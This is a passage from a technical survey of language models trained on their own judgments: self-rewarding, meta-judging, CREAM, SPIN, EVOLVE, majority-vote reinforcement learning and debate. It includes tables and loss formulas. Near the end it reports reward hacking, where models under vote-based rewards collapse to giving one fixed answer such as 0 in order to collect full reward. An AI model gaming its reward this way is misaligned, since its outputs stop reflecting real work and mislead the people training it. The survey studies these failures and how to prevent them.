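The comparison with 32 solutions doesn't isolate the effect of critique. The pipeline used more elaborate prompts, and its developers ran it as many times as needed to get a correct solution. Gemini also nearly always exhausted its thinking budget on the first draft, so the second step gave it more budget to finish the work. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with a general claim that models cannot correct their own reasoning.

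### Revisions as training data

A developer could turn each draft and revision into a preference pair, with the revision as the chosen answer. The last column of the table above then gives the share of correct labels among pairs with one right and one wrong answer. The SAT pairs would be excellent training data, but for Llama-3.1 70B on BoolQ, most of these labels would be wrong.

A model that revises poorly may still be useful as a judge for training. Revision requires deciding whether a single answer needs changing and then finding a better one, while labeling a preference pair only requires comparing two existing answers. A judge that is right 60 percent of the time is unreliable for revising individual answers, but its labels are still informative, and training can average over thousands of them. The self-rewarding procedure of Yuan and colleagues also scores answers without an editing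 history, so it avoids the particular inflation seen in the essay loop.

An inflated essay affects one conversation, while training carries the judge's mistakes into every later answer. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reports a retraining run in which the share of answers the judge passed rose from 72 to 94 percent while accuracy stayed near 20 percent.

Tests of frozen models also don't show how well a model could learn to revise. EVOLVE trains that ability directly. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model trained to check its own proofs. Its proofs kept improving as the maximum number of successive attempts rose from one to eight.

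## Experiments in which a model retrains on its own judgments

The self-rewarding experiment by Yuan and colleagues is the best known of its kind, but it ran for too few rounds to show whether the judge's recurring errors would eventually outweigh the gains. Most of its successors try to fix one particular weakness in it.

### Self-Rewarding Language Models

Training began with Llama 2 70B, an open model that Meta released in 2023. Supervised fine-tuning on the human-written examples and the judging examples produced a first model, M1. One self-rewarding round turned M1 into M2, and another turned M2 into M3. Only the last two of the paper's three iterations therefore used the model's own judgments.

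The judging examples mattered a great deal. When Yuan and colleagues left them out, the model's scores usually converged on four out of five. Most answers tied, and the loop yielded only 541 pairs in one round and 429 in the next. Those models ended up far behind M2 and M3. The wording of the scoring prompt mattered too. Before it had seen any judging examples, the model agreed with human rankings on 65.1 percent of pairs when the prompt told it to add up points for separate merits. With a prompt that described five levels of quality and asked it to pick one, agreement was 26.6 percent. (A figure so far below one half suggests that ties counted as misses.)

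| Measure | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) | 9.9 | 15.4 | 20.4 |
| MT-Bench score (out of 10) | 6.78 | 7.01 | 7.25 |
| Pairs ranked as people ranked them (%) | 78.7 | 80.4 | 81.7 |
| Average answer length on AlpacaEval | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| GSM8K accuracy (%) | 60.3 | 59.3 | 57.7 |
| Natural Questions accuracy (%) | 35.5 | 33.1 | 31.9 |

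GPT-4 was the judge for the first two rows. It also preferred M2 to M1 on 55.5 percent of 256 test prompts and M1 to M2 on 11.7 percent, with ties on the rest. M3 beat M2 on 47.7 percent and lost on 12.5 percent. At the time, M3's win rate put it above Claude 2 and one version of GPT-4 on the AlpacaEval leaderboard. Those models are now obsolete, so the ranking is mainly of historical interest.

M3's answers were 2.3 times as long as M1's, and the win rates did not correct for length. Length-controlled AlpacaEval appeared only later that year. If GPT-4, like the self-trained judge, rated long answers higher, part of the gain came from length alone. As a check, the researchers themselves compared answers to 50 prompts without knowing which model had written them, and also found that later models had a larger advantage over a baseline. But human readers can favour longer answers too, so this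 check does not rule out an effect of length.

The human data improved judging more than self-training did. Accuracy was 65.1 percent after training on the instruction examples alone and 78.7 percent when the judging examples were added. Self-training added only three more points, on a test set of 541 examples. People wrote the answers in that test, so it doesn't measure how well M2 ranked two of its own answers. M3, the best judge, never labelled a training pair, so an updated judge was used in only one round. No run kept M1 as the judge throughout for comparison, so the experiment can't show whether updating the judge helped.

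Between M1 and M3, scores fell on seven of nine tests with answer keys, including tests of science questions and everyday reasoning. Yuan and colleagues describe the results as roughly stable and suggest that chat-style prompts did not exercise these skills. That is plausible, but the only measurements made without an AI judge or a human reader showed no sign of improvement. Scores on AlpacaEval's mathematics and logic questions did not improve either.

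They ran the loop on only one model, and left safety and reward hacking for later work. Huang, Wang and Zhang (2026) address safety directly in *SPA*. Their model generates, evaluates and refines its own answers under a strict order of priorities. An answer must first meet a threshold for harmlessness or honesty, and only then does helpfulness count. A single score out of five cannot express this order, because enough helpfulness could offset some harm. Training also gives more weight to pairs with a confident verdict and a large gap. They report more helpful answers without a loss of safety.

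### Training the judge

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* trained the model on pairs of answers, and its judging improved as a side effect. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) also trains it on pairs of judgments. The model writes seven answers to each prompt and scores each answer eleven times, with written reasons. It then takes the answer whose scores varied most and, in a third role as meta-judge, compares the judgments of that answer two at a time, in both orders, to decide which applied the scoring rules better. An Elo calculation, the method used to rank chess players, turns the comparisons into one rating per judgment. The best and worst judgments form a preference pair for DPO.

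The method also controls length when it picks pairs of answers. If $S_{\max}$ and $S_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest scores for a prompt, the chosen answer is the shortest one that scores at least

$$(1-\rho)\,S_{\max} + \rho\, S_{\min},$$

and the rejected answer is the longest one in a matching band at the bottom. With scores between 3.8 and 4.8 and $\rho = 0.4$, the chosen answer is the shortest of those that score 4.4 or more, and the rejected answer is the longest of those at 4.2 or less. A long answer now wins only if it scores clearly better.

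The researchers started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and ran four rounds, training the judge in the first two. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-controlled win rate rose from 25.5 percent after preliminary fine-tuning to 39.4 percent, while answers stayed at about 2,000 characters. A comparison run with length control but no meta-judge reached 35.5 percent, so most of the gain came without training the judge. After three rounds, the two runs were 0.6 points apart. On Arena-Hard, a set of more difficult user questions, the final scores were 29.1 percent with the meta-judge and 27.3 percent without it, each with a margin of about two points. GPT-4 judged the answers on both benchmarks.

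There is little evidence that the judge improved. GPT-4 supplied reference labels for 170 pairs of answers from the original model. After round four, the judge from the meta-rewarding run agreed with 57.4 percent of these labels and the judge from the comparison run with 53.0 percent, a difference of about eight pairs. In a test closer to the training loop, each judge picked the best and worst of its own seven answers. GPT-4 agreed with 64.5 percent of one judge's choices and 64.4 percent of the other's. Agreement with human rankings improved at first but did not stay higher.

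Meanwhile the meta-judge became more biased. Before the first round it preferred the judgment with the higher score in 63.0 percent of comparisons, and afterwards in 97.7 percent. When the two scores were equal, its preference for the judgment in first position grew from 47.8 to 87.8 percent. Training on its verdicts led the judge to give higher scores, with the average rising from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5 in two rounds. When nearly every answer scores close to the maximum, the judge has little room to mark one as better. Nothing in the loop checks the meta-judge, so adding one moves the problem of unchecked judgment up a level.

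### Agreement between rounds

Another approach is to accept that many labels will be wrong and limit the harm they do. Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, worked with versions of Llama-2 and Llama-3 of about 7 billion parameters. Models of that size judge poorly from a written prompt, and in their experiments such judging lowered performance in the first round. They therefore used a score that needs no prompt, the DPO reward without the factor $\beta$ and with the initial model as the reference:

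$$r_t(x,y) = \log \pi_t(y \mid x) - \log \pi_0(y \mid x).$$

The model writes five answers to each prompt. The current model ranks them by this score, and so does the model from the previous round. CREAM then calculates $C$, the share of answer pairs that both models put in the same order, averaged over all prompts. Training uses every chosen-rejected pair in both directions:

$$\mathcal{L} = C\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_w, y_l) + (1-C)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_l, y_w).$$

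Ordinary DPO can lower its loss on a pair indefinitely by driving the two rewards further apart. The mixed loss has a minimum where the chosen answer's reward exceeds the other's by $\log\frac{C}{1-C}$, which is 1.0 for $C = 0.73$ and 2.4 for $C = 0.92$. The less the two models agree, the smaller the reward gap the new model is trained toward.

On five tests with answer keys, the plain loop raised Llama-3's average accuracy from 80.2 to 80.7 percent in two rounds, and CREAM raised it to 83.4. The method's effect was clearer with Llama-2, whose accuracy fell from 49.4 to 40.1 percent with the plain loop but rose to 50.5 with CREAM. With an outside reward model that also had access to the correct labels, Llama-2 reached 59.4. CREAM thus prevented the decline but achieved only a small part of the improvement possible with better feedback. Scoring against exact answers avoids evaluator bias and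 doesn't reward padding, so these results are stronger evidence than a win rate, although the training prompts came from the same benchmarks as the test questions.

Wang, He and colleagues say the method is meant to learn less from pairs of responses that are similar in quality. But the algorithm applies a single value of $C$ to a whole round, so it treats a clear pair the same as a close one. Agreement between successive models is also a poor measure of correctness, since a model inherits most of its predecessor's mistakes. In the Llama-3 run, agreement rose from 0.73 to 0.92, while ranking accuracy stayed at 70 percent or less. By then the labels were considerably less reliable than the loss implied. Even so, the researchers continued to a sixth model and report that the method helped prevent degeneration over these longer runs.

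### When chosen and rejected answers grow alike

The chosen and rejected answers used for training can also become too similar, because as a model improves, its worst answers improve along with its best and its answers become less varied. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, ran the plain procedure on Llama-3.1-8B for four rounds and had GPT-4o-mini score the training pairs. The score gap between chosen and rejected answers shrank to a ninth of its original size, and the model's internal representations of the two answers became more similar.

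They explain the consequences through the gradient of the DPO loss. For one pair it is

$$-\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w)\big)\,\Big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\Big].$$

If the two answers were identical, the bracket would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the pair. They prove that the bracket is at most a constant times the distance between the two representations, so it vanishes as the representations converge. The constant depends on the answers, and the proof assumes a smooth model and a one-to-one match between answers and representations, conditions that real models meet only loosely.

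Noise in the scores is probably at least as much of a problem. Suppose the difference between two scores contains random error with a standard deviation of 1. If the true gap is 0.9, the judge picks the better answer 82 percent of the time. With a gap one ninth as large, it does so 54 percent of the time. Even if the optimiser compensated for the smaller gradient, the model would be training on labels barely better than chance.

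The remedy is to take the chosen and rejected answers from different generations of the model. In each round, the current model and the original fine-tuned model each write seven answers to a prompt, and the current model scores all fourteen. The current model's highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen one, and the lowest-scoring of the fourteen, which often comes from the original model, becomes the rejected one. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model, which writes seven more answers. The best of these replaces the chosen answer if it scores higher. Training then restarts from the current model with the updated pairs.

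On Llama-3.1-8B, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 8.7 percent to 27.9 percent after two rounds of the new method, compared with 19.9 percent after four rounds of the plain loop. Most of the difference came from the old rejected answers, since a version that used them without the future model reached 25.7 percent in four rounds. Wang, Wang and colleagues compared two rounds with four to equalise computation, because each round of their method trains twice. Their method still had to generate more text, with 210,000 answers in total against 140,000 for the plain loop, assuming the plain loop also drew seven answers per prompt.

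The method beat the plain loop on length-controlled win rate for all five models tested, but the margin varied widely. Qwen2.5-7B scored 34.0 percent with the method and 21.5 percent with the plain loop. For Llama-3.2-3B, the raw win rate more than doubled, from 3.4 to 8.2 percent, but controlling for length removed nearly all of the advantage, leaving 3.41 percent with the method and 3.37 percent with the plain loop.

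GPT-4o evaluated the benchmarks and had also filtered the examples that taught the models to judge. The researchers kept only examples on which GPT-4o's ranking matched the original ratings. The loop's judge and the final evaluator may therefore share preferences that human readers do not have. Gains were smaller on tests with answer keys. Llama-3.1-8B improved from 53.0 to 56.3 percent on GSM8K, compared with 55.0 for the plain loop, and from 22.0 to 26.2 percent on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. These gains are modest, but the original experiment produced declines.

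Old answers keep the gap wide partly by making the comparison easier. A model that has already learned not to write like an earlier version of itself may learn little from seeing that version's worst answer again. The new method also cannot fix a loop whose judge has failed, and Wang, Wang and colleagues say it works only if plain self-rewarding produces at least some improvement. When they replaced the model's own judgments with those of AutoJ-13B, a separate judge model, both plain self-rewarding and the new method did better.

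### Judging single steps

Whole-answer scores have another weakness in mathematics. If a ten-step solution goes wrong at the seventh step, rejecting it also lowers the probability of the six correct steps before it. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) has the model judge individual steps instead. The model searches for a solution one step at a time, compares candidate steps using a judging prompt, and forms a preference pair at each step. DPO then trains the model on these pairs.

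Both candidates follow the same earlier text, so the comparison isolates one decision, and the total length of the solution has less influence on the verdict. The first judging examples come from a tree search, followed by filtering and annotation, so this loop also starts with outside help. Judging steps still requires a competent judge. A step can be valid without helping to solve the problem, and a judge that looks at it in isolation may not notice.

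### A fixed answer as the winner

SPIN, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, needs no judge because the chosen answer is always written by a person and the rejected answer is always the latest model's own. Yuan and colleagues point out that every prompt therefore needs a human answer, and that progress stops when the model writes as well as people do.

The DPO gradient shows why. At the start of a round, the model and its reference are identical, so every pair has the same weight of one half. If the model's answers have the same distribution as the human ones, the two gradients in the bracket cancel on average, and the loop stops changing the model. A self-rewarding loop has no such stopping point, because the judge can nearly always rank one sample above another, whether or not the difference is real.

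Using fixed answers as the winners in preference training becomes harmful once the model's own answers are better. Zeng, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving LLMs’ Self-Refinement Capability via Iterative Preference Optimization*, ran SPIN on a version of Llama-3.1-8B already trained with supervised fine-tuning and one stage of DPO. They used the preferred answers in a public dataset as winners. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 17.9 percent to 15.5 and then 13.2. They attribute the drop to the model's own answers often being better than the dataset's, so that the labels favored the worse answer. In the experiments of Wang, Wang and colleagues, three of four SPIN rounds also ended clearly below the starting model, and the fourth barely above it.

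### Training refinement and preference together

Zeng and colleagues proposed EVOLVE, which uses the model's revisions as a source of better answers. Small models are not good at this without training. When the researchers asked three instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to refine their answers repeatedly, an outside reward model scored the refined versions lower in nearly every case. EVOLVE therefore teaches refinement from the start. Its supervised fine-tuning loss for one example is

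$$-\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \;-\; \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x, y_l, z),$$

where $z$ is an instruction to improve the given answer. The first term teaches the model to write the good answer directly, and the second to write it after seeing the bad one. The preference stage also combines two losses, ordinary DPO for direct answers and a similar loss for refinements. In each later round, the model answers new prompts, refines every answer three times, and trains on pairs drawn from the four versions.

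The simplest variant always marks the first answer as rejected and the third refinement as chosen, without a judge comparing them. The outside reward model rated the refinement higher in more than 60 percent of pairs. With this rule, the win rate for direct answers rose from 19.1 percent to 23.9 percent after one round and 28.4 percent after two. When the model refined its answers three times at the time of use, the win rate reached 41.3 percent.

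The headline result of 62.3 percent came from a different variant, in which an outside reward model picked the pairs. That model had about as many parameters as Llama-3.1-8B, but it specialised in scoring answers and led its class on a public ranking, so it added judgment that the answering model lacked. The answers behind that result also took four model calls each, while GPT-4o used one per answer in the comparison. With direct answers, this variant scored 45.0 percent. Both variants began with tens of thousands of preference pairs from existing datasets, far more outside data than the 3,200 examples in the original experiment.

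Tests with answer keys support a real gain in the variant with the reward model. On MATH, refinement initially raised accuracy from 32.8 to 45.5 percent. After two rounds of training, direct answers reached 48.7 percent and refinement added only 1.4 points. These results suggest that training moved most of the gain from revision into the model's first attempt. This is the amortisation that sharpening theory describes, and it leaves less for the model to learn from in the next round.

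### Filtering without rejected answers

All the methods above learn from rejected answers. Yuan and colleagues also tried fine-tuning on answers with a perfect score instead, but adding 11,254 of them brought no improvement. I-SHEEP (Iterative Self-Enhancement Paradigm; Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gets better results from such data. It starts from a base model and a small set of seed tasks. The model writes about 10,000 instructions with answers, rates each pair for quality and for how well the answer follows the instruction, and discards pairs below a threshold. The base model then learns from the rest, and the resulting model writes the data for the next round.

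They tested models of very different sizes on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as writing a required number of words. The figures are the percentages of prompts on which the model followed every instruction under the strict criterion.

| Qwen-1.5 model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8B | 15.5 | 16.3 | 13.7 | | | |
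| 7B | 28.5 | 30.1 | 29.2 | | | |
| 14B | 28.8 | 30.9 | 30.1 | | | |
| 32B | 33.5 | 36.0 | 36.4 | 33.8 | | |
| 72B | 35.7 | 37.3 | 41.2 | 42.1 | 44.5 | 42.3 |

The larger models improved for longer, as expected if they judge their own work better. The exact stopping points are less certain. IFEval has 541 prompts, which gives a sampling error of about two points, so the changes in the smaller models could be due to chance. The 72B model's rise of nearly nine points is well beyond that error and was measured without an AI judge.

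Gains stopped at different times on other tests. The 72B model's MT-Bench score fell from 7.97 in round three to 5.45 in round four, while its IFEval score was still rising. Liang and colleagues attribute the drop to training data that contained only single exchanges, whereas MT-Bench also tests follow-up questions. Small models lost factual recall. The 7B model's score on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, fell from 51.0 percent before training to 40.5 percent after three rounds.

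The self-ratings improved the 72B model's results only in the third round. They gave no advantage after two rounds, but after the third the model scored about 42 percent with ratings and 37.5 percent without them. Filtering out high-perplexity text is a mild form of sharpening, since it keeps text to which the model already assigns high probability. This filter did worse, and the score fell from 36.6 to 33.3 percent over three rounds.

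A further comparison, of three training methods, is relevant to how errors accumulate. After three rounds, training the base model on only the newest data gave 41.2 percent, continuing from the latest model gave 38.6 percent, and training the base model on the pooled data from all rounds gave 37.5 percent. Singh and colleagues had found that restarting from the base model preserved related skills when an outside check marked the answers. These results suggest that restarting also helps when the model marks its own answers, though each method was run only once.

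### Gains side by side

The table compares each method with the plain self-rewarding loop from the same paper. All figures are percentages, and the AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled win rates for direct answers.

| Method | Model | Rounds | Measure | Start | Plain loop | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Rewarding | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 4 | AlpacaEval 2 | 25.5 | 35.5 | 39.4 |
| CREAM | Llama-3 | 2 | Five answer-key tests | 80.2 | 80.7 | 83.4 |
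| CREAM | Llama-2 | 2 | Five answer-key tests | 49.4 | 40.1 | 50.5 |
| Temporal Self-Rewarding | Llama-3.1-8B | 2 (plain loop: 4) | AlpacaEval 2 | 8.7 | 19.9 | 27.9 |
| EVOLVE, fixed rule | Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | AlpacaEval 2 | 19.1 | 18.2 | 28.4 |
| EVOLVE, outside reward model | Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | AlpacaEval 2 | 19.1 | 18.2 | 45.0 |
| I-SHEEP | Qwen-1.5 72B | 5 | IFEval | 35.7 (round 1) | not tested | 44.5 |

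Absolute scores are not comparable across rows because the starting models and evaluators differ. All the AlpacaEval rows use an AI judge. Length control removes the bias toward longer answers, which the judge may share with the training loop, but the judge can still favor answers for a confident tone or tidy layout.

The plain loop's results vary so much that it is hard to say when its gains stop. Zeng and colleagues saw the win rate rise from 17.9 to 19.3 percent in one round and slip to 18.2 in the next. In the temporal experiments, the win rate on AlpacaEval was still rising in round four, although the score on Arena-Hard had peaked in round three. The starting model may explain some of this variation. Zeng and colleagues began with a model that had already been through preference training, so it perhaps had less ability left to draw out. But *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* also started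 from a finished chat model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and its plain loop with length control still added ten points in four rounds, nearly all of them in the first three. Each of these plain runs was also the baseline for a rival method, whose developers had less reason to tune the baseline well.

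## Experiments with several models or with votes

Voting scores an answer by how many other answers match it, rather than by a judge's opinion. The idea is that a question has many wrong answers but usually only one right one, so separate attempts that agree are probably right. Most of these experiments use mathematics because a program must be able to compare the final answers.

### When agreement is evidence

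Suppose three judges are each right 70 percent of the time and their errors are independent. At least two of them are right $0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 78.4$ percent of the time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the general formula. For an odd number $N$ of votes, each right with probability $p$,

$$\Pr[\text{majority correct}] = \sum_{k > N/2} \binom{N}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{N-k},$$

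which approaches 1 as $N$ grows if $p$ is above one half. Below one half, voting makes things worse. At 40 percent each, three judges produce a correct majority only 35.2 percent of the time.

Shared errors reduce or remove the benefit of voting. If the three judges are always right or wrong together, the majority is right 70 percent of the time, the same as one judge. If they are right or wrong together on half of the questions and independently on the other half, the majority is right 74.2 percent of the time.

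The threshold of one half applies when there are only two possible answers. With many, the right answer only has to be more common than any single wrong one. In *Multiagent Finetuning* (Subramaniam, Du and colleagues, 2025), the small open model Mistral 7B solved 10.8 percent of the arithmetic problems it was given. A vote among three answers raised this to 14.8 percent, because wrong answers seldom match.

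Voting among samples from one model can also lower accuracy, even though the samples for a given question are independent draws, because some questions are much harder for the model than others. Suppose a model answering yes-or-no questions is right 95 percent of the time on six in ten of them and 32.5 percent of the time on the rest. A single answer is right 70 percent of the time on average. A very large vote is right on the first group and wrong on the second, so it scores 60 percent.

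*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two causes of a wrong vote. Either the model's most common answer is wrong, or the sample is too small and a less common answer happens to win. More samples help only in the second case.

### Debate to consensus

In debate to consensus, several copies of a model answer a question, then each reads the others' answers and writes a new one. After a fixed number of rounds, a vote rather than a human judge settles the result. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023) introduced the procedure and reported higher accuracy than single-model methods on six tasks. The debated answers were also less likely to contain false facts that the models were unsure of. This makes sense because an invented date tends to change from one sample to the next, so the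 copies disagree about it.

Debate also beat simple voting in Subramaniam and colleagues' experiments. On the easier levels of MATH, GPT-3.5 scored 46.8 percent with single answers, 51.4 percent with a vote among three copies, and 55.7 percent with debate. However, three copies debating for two rounds write more answers than three copies voting once, so some of the advantage may come from the extra computation.

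Unanimity after a debate is weaker evidence that an answer is correct than unanimity before it. If two of three copies of a model start with the same wrong answer and the third switches to it, the final vote is unanimous. Someone who saw only that vote could not distinguish this case from one where all three copies found the right answer independently. This matters when the agreed answer becomes a pseudo-label for training.

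### Training copies to differ

Subramaniam and colleagues used such pseudo-labels to train a group of models. They started with six copies of one model. Three were generation agents, which wrote first answers, and three were critics, which revised them. A round of training ran as follows.

1. The generation agents answered each of 500 problems.
2. Each critic read a summary of the other answers and wrote a revised one. A vote on the last answers gave the pseudo-label.
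3. Each generation agent trained on those of its own first answers that matched the pseudo-label.
4. Each critic trained on debates that ended at the pseudo-label. In some, the first answer had been different, which taught the critic to make corrections. In others it had been the same, which taught the critic to keep a good answer.

Since every copy learned only from its own text, small differences between the copies could grow. The table gives percent accuracy on MATH after one round, with a standard error of about two points.

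| Model | Single answer, untrained | Debate, untrained | One trained model, single answer | One trained model debating itself | Separately trained copies debating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 46.8 | 55.7 | 48.9 | 56.8 | 60.6 |
| Phi-3 | 45.6 | 53.4 | 50.2 | 56.8 | 58.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 16.6 | 18.2 | 17.2 | 19.2 | 22.5 |
| Llama-3 8B | 46.8 | 51.6 | 48.8 | 52.4 | 57.4 |

Much of the improvement over single answers comes from debate at the time of use. Training one model on the agreed answers adds one to three points to the score from debate, and training separate copies adds another two to five. Each difference is close to the margin of error, but the gains appear in all four models.

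The advantage of separate copies is clearer over several rounds. After five rounds, the group reached 66.0 percent with Phi-3 and 28.2 percent with Mistral. A single model trained in the same way stopped improving after the first round and then declined, while its answers became more alike. The separately trained copies kept their variety, and by one measure it grew, as each critic assigned steadily lower probability to the others' outputs.

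This is good evidence that variety lets a loop run longer, though it comes from two small models on one dataset. The loop also produces a group of models that still has to debate every question. With open models, the group used 120 to 240 gigabytes of graphics memory and took 12 to 24 hours to answer the test questions.

### Copies or different models

Copies of a model that phrase their solutions differently may still share a misconception from pretraining. Their errors are then not independent, and voting will favor the wrong answer. Models with different training are more likely to catch each other's mistakes.

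*MACPO* (2024) uses such differences by pairing weaker teacher models with stronger students. In every round, each side trains on good answers written by the other. The rejected answers come from copies of each model fine-tuned on bad behaviour. The chosen answer is therefore unfamiliar to the model being trained, while the rejected one is familiar, and this contrast gives preference training something to learn from. A student that has become better than its teacher may learn to prefer a worse answer to its own, which is also a risk with SPIN's fixed answers.

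Mixing models therefore helps only if they are about equally good. If a model that is right 80 percent of the time is combined by majority vote with two independent models that are each right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right 74.4 percent of the time, which is worse than the strong model alone. If the two weaker models are each right 70 percent of the time, the majority is right 82.6 percent of the time.

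No experiment described here compares training a mixed group of model families with training a group of copies using the same compute, so the evidence for mixing is indirect. In the 2025 solver-verifier experiments, answers from DeepSeek-V3 helped mainly where that model was well ahead. The 2026 measurements of judges are more discouraging, because even different types of judge tended to fail on the same prompts. Adding a model from a different family probably helps more than adding another copy, but its vote should count for less than an independent vote.

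### Training on the majority answer

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used majority votes as the reward for reinforcement learning. The name stands for test-time reinforcement learning, because the model trains on the test questions themselves, without seeing the answer key. For each question, the procedure repeats these steps.

1. The model writes 64 solutions, and a program extracts the final answer from each.
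2. The most common final answer becomes the pseudo-label.
3. Of the 64 solutions, 32 go into training. Each gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it does not.
4. The algorithm compares each reward $r_i$ with the others for the same question, using $\hat A_i = (r_i - \text{mean})/\text{standard deviation}$. It makes solutions with a positive $\hat A_i$ more likely and the rest less likely.

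The updated model then votes again, so the labels can improve along with the model. The table shows the average accuracy of single answers, in percent, on AIME 2024 (a competition with 30 difficult problems) and MATH-500 (a sample of 500 problems from MATH).

| Model | AIME 2024, before | AIME 2024, after | MATH-500, before | MATH-500, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 | 40.2 | 46.7 | 83.4 |
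| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 | 24.0 | 55.8 | 83.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 | 10.0 | 48.6 | 63.7 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 0.8 | 0.0 | 40.8 | 51.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B | 51.7 | 69.2 | 89.6 | 90.9 |

On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the changes were much smaller, from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 4.9. This may be partly because GPQA is multiple choice, so wrong answers can't vary as much as they do on open-ended math problems.

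Some of the largest gains probably have little to do with mathematics. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 25.9 percent of the easiest problems in MATH-500 and 36.3 percent of those of medium difficulty. Because it did worse on the easier problems, it was probably failing at something other than mathematics, such as finishing its answer in the required form. Training raised its score on the easiest problems to 71.2 percent and cut the average length of those solutions from 2,339 to 624 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. On the hardest problems, accuracy rose from 22.3 to 39.2 percent.

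Zuo and colleagues were surprised that training worked on AIME, where only 37 percent of the first pseudo-labels for Qwen2.5-Math-7B were right. They point out that 92 percent of the rewards were still correct. A wrong answer correctly gets a reward of 0 if it differs from the pseudo-label, even when the pseudo-label is also wrong. This happened often because the model's wrong answers were so scattered that even its most common answer made up only 16.6 percent of the total.

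The 92 percent makes that explanation look stronger than it is. Suppose that of 100 solutions to one question, 17 share a wrong answer, 8 are right, and the other 75 are spread over other wrong answers. The label is wrong, but 75 of the 100 rewards are correct. Every positive reward still goes to the shared wrong answer. $\hat A_i$ is 2.2 for those 17 solutions and −0.45 for all the others, including the 8 right ones. Training on such a question pushes the model toward the wrong answer, so any benefit has to come from questions where the label is right.

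The AIME result fits this reading. Before training, votes were right on 37 percent of the questions, and after training, single answers were right 40.2 percent of the time. The model mostly learned to produce in one attempt what a vote had already found, which is sharpening towards the most common final answer. Training went further on AMC, a set of somewhat easier competition problems, where the 1.5-billion-parameter model's single answers scored more than 20 points higher than its original 16-answer vote. Training on one test also raised scores on the others, so the models did more than memorise answers to particular questions.

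### What happens when training continues

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) ran essentially the same method on larger training sets, with 32 solutions per question. They used Qwen2.5-Math-7B in all runs and tested it on separate competition problems. With 12,000 problems from MATH or 919 from older AIME contests, training on votes matched the peak scores of training on the answer key. With DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, scores at first rose together under both methods. After about 400 to 600 steps, the score of the voting run peaked at 75 percent of the answer-key run's final score and then collapsed. Longer training on MATH also ended in collapse.

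During the collapse, the model's reward jumped to nearly its maximum. The model wrote essentially random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question. Any fixed answer earns full reward under this rule because all the solutions then agree.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives two examples from Qwen2.5-3B after 846 steps of training on science questions, one about preparing a sugar solution and the other about the top speed of a wheel. The model correctly worked out 68.4 grams and $\tau_0/k$, but gave 0 as its final answer to each. All its solutions agreed on 0, so it received full reward. Evidently the model could still solve the problems, but training had led it to give a final answer regardless of what it had worked out.

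This failure is worse than the sharpening that *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) derives for majority-vote rewards. With sharpening alone, the model would stay right on every question where its most common answer was right at the start. A model that gives the same answer to every question loses those correct answers too. Such an answer can probably spread because the model uses the same parameters for all questions. Training that makes "0" more likely on one question makes it slightly more likely on others, and it is rewarded wherever it becomes the most common answer.

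TTRL may have avoided collapse because its dataset was small. Shafayat and colleagues also trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 and saw accuracy level off instead of falling. They suggest that with so few questions the model soon settles on one answer to each. Once all solutions to a question agree, their rewards are equal, every $\hat A_i$ is zero, and training stops changing the model. A large dataset keeps supplying questions on which the answers still differ, so training keeps pushing the model toward agreement. But a small dataset does not guarantee useful labels. *From the Inside Out* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on the same 30 problems and found that agreement rose much faster with voted labels than with true ones, without a matching gain in accuracy.

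Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies:

- Stopping early worked, and a labelled sample of 1 percent of DAPO was enough to find the right moment.
- Taking all the pseudo-labels from the original model, so that they never changed, kept training stable and gave about the same accuracy.
- Training on only the easiest third of DAPO prevented the collapse for three passes through the data. Choosing the questions by how strongly the votes agreed, which requires no answer key, also worked.

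The fixed labels amount to a frozen judge. In this experiment, updating the judge contributed instability and little else.

### Votes from a different view

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, tried to make agreement harder to fake. In their first method, another model rephrases every question, and the majority answer to each wording serves as the label for the other. In the second, the labels come from votes among the answers of a teacher, which is a slowly changing average of the model's earlier versions. At each step, the teacher's old parameters get a weight of between 99 and 99.99 percent in the average, and the current model's parameters get the rest. A third method combines the two. The table shows results, in percent, for Qwen3-8B-Base trained on about 14,000 DAPO problems.

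| Training signal | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AMC | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 27.8 | 72.4 | 20.9 | 3.8 |
| Plain majority vote | 91.7 | 78.6 | 50.0 | 11.3 |
| Rephrased questions | 88.0 | 78.4 | 51.2 | 11.9 |
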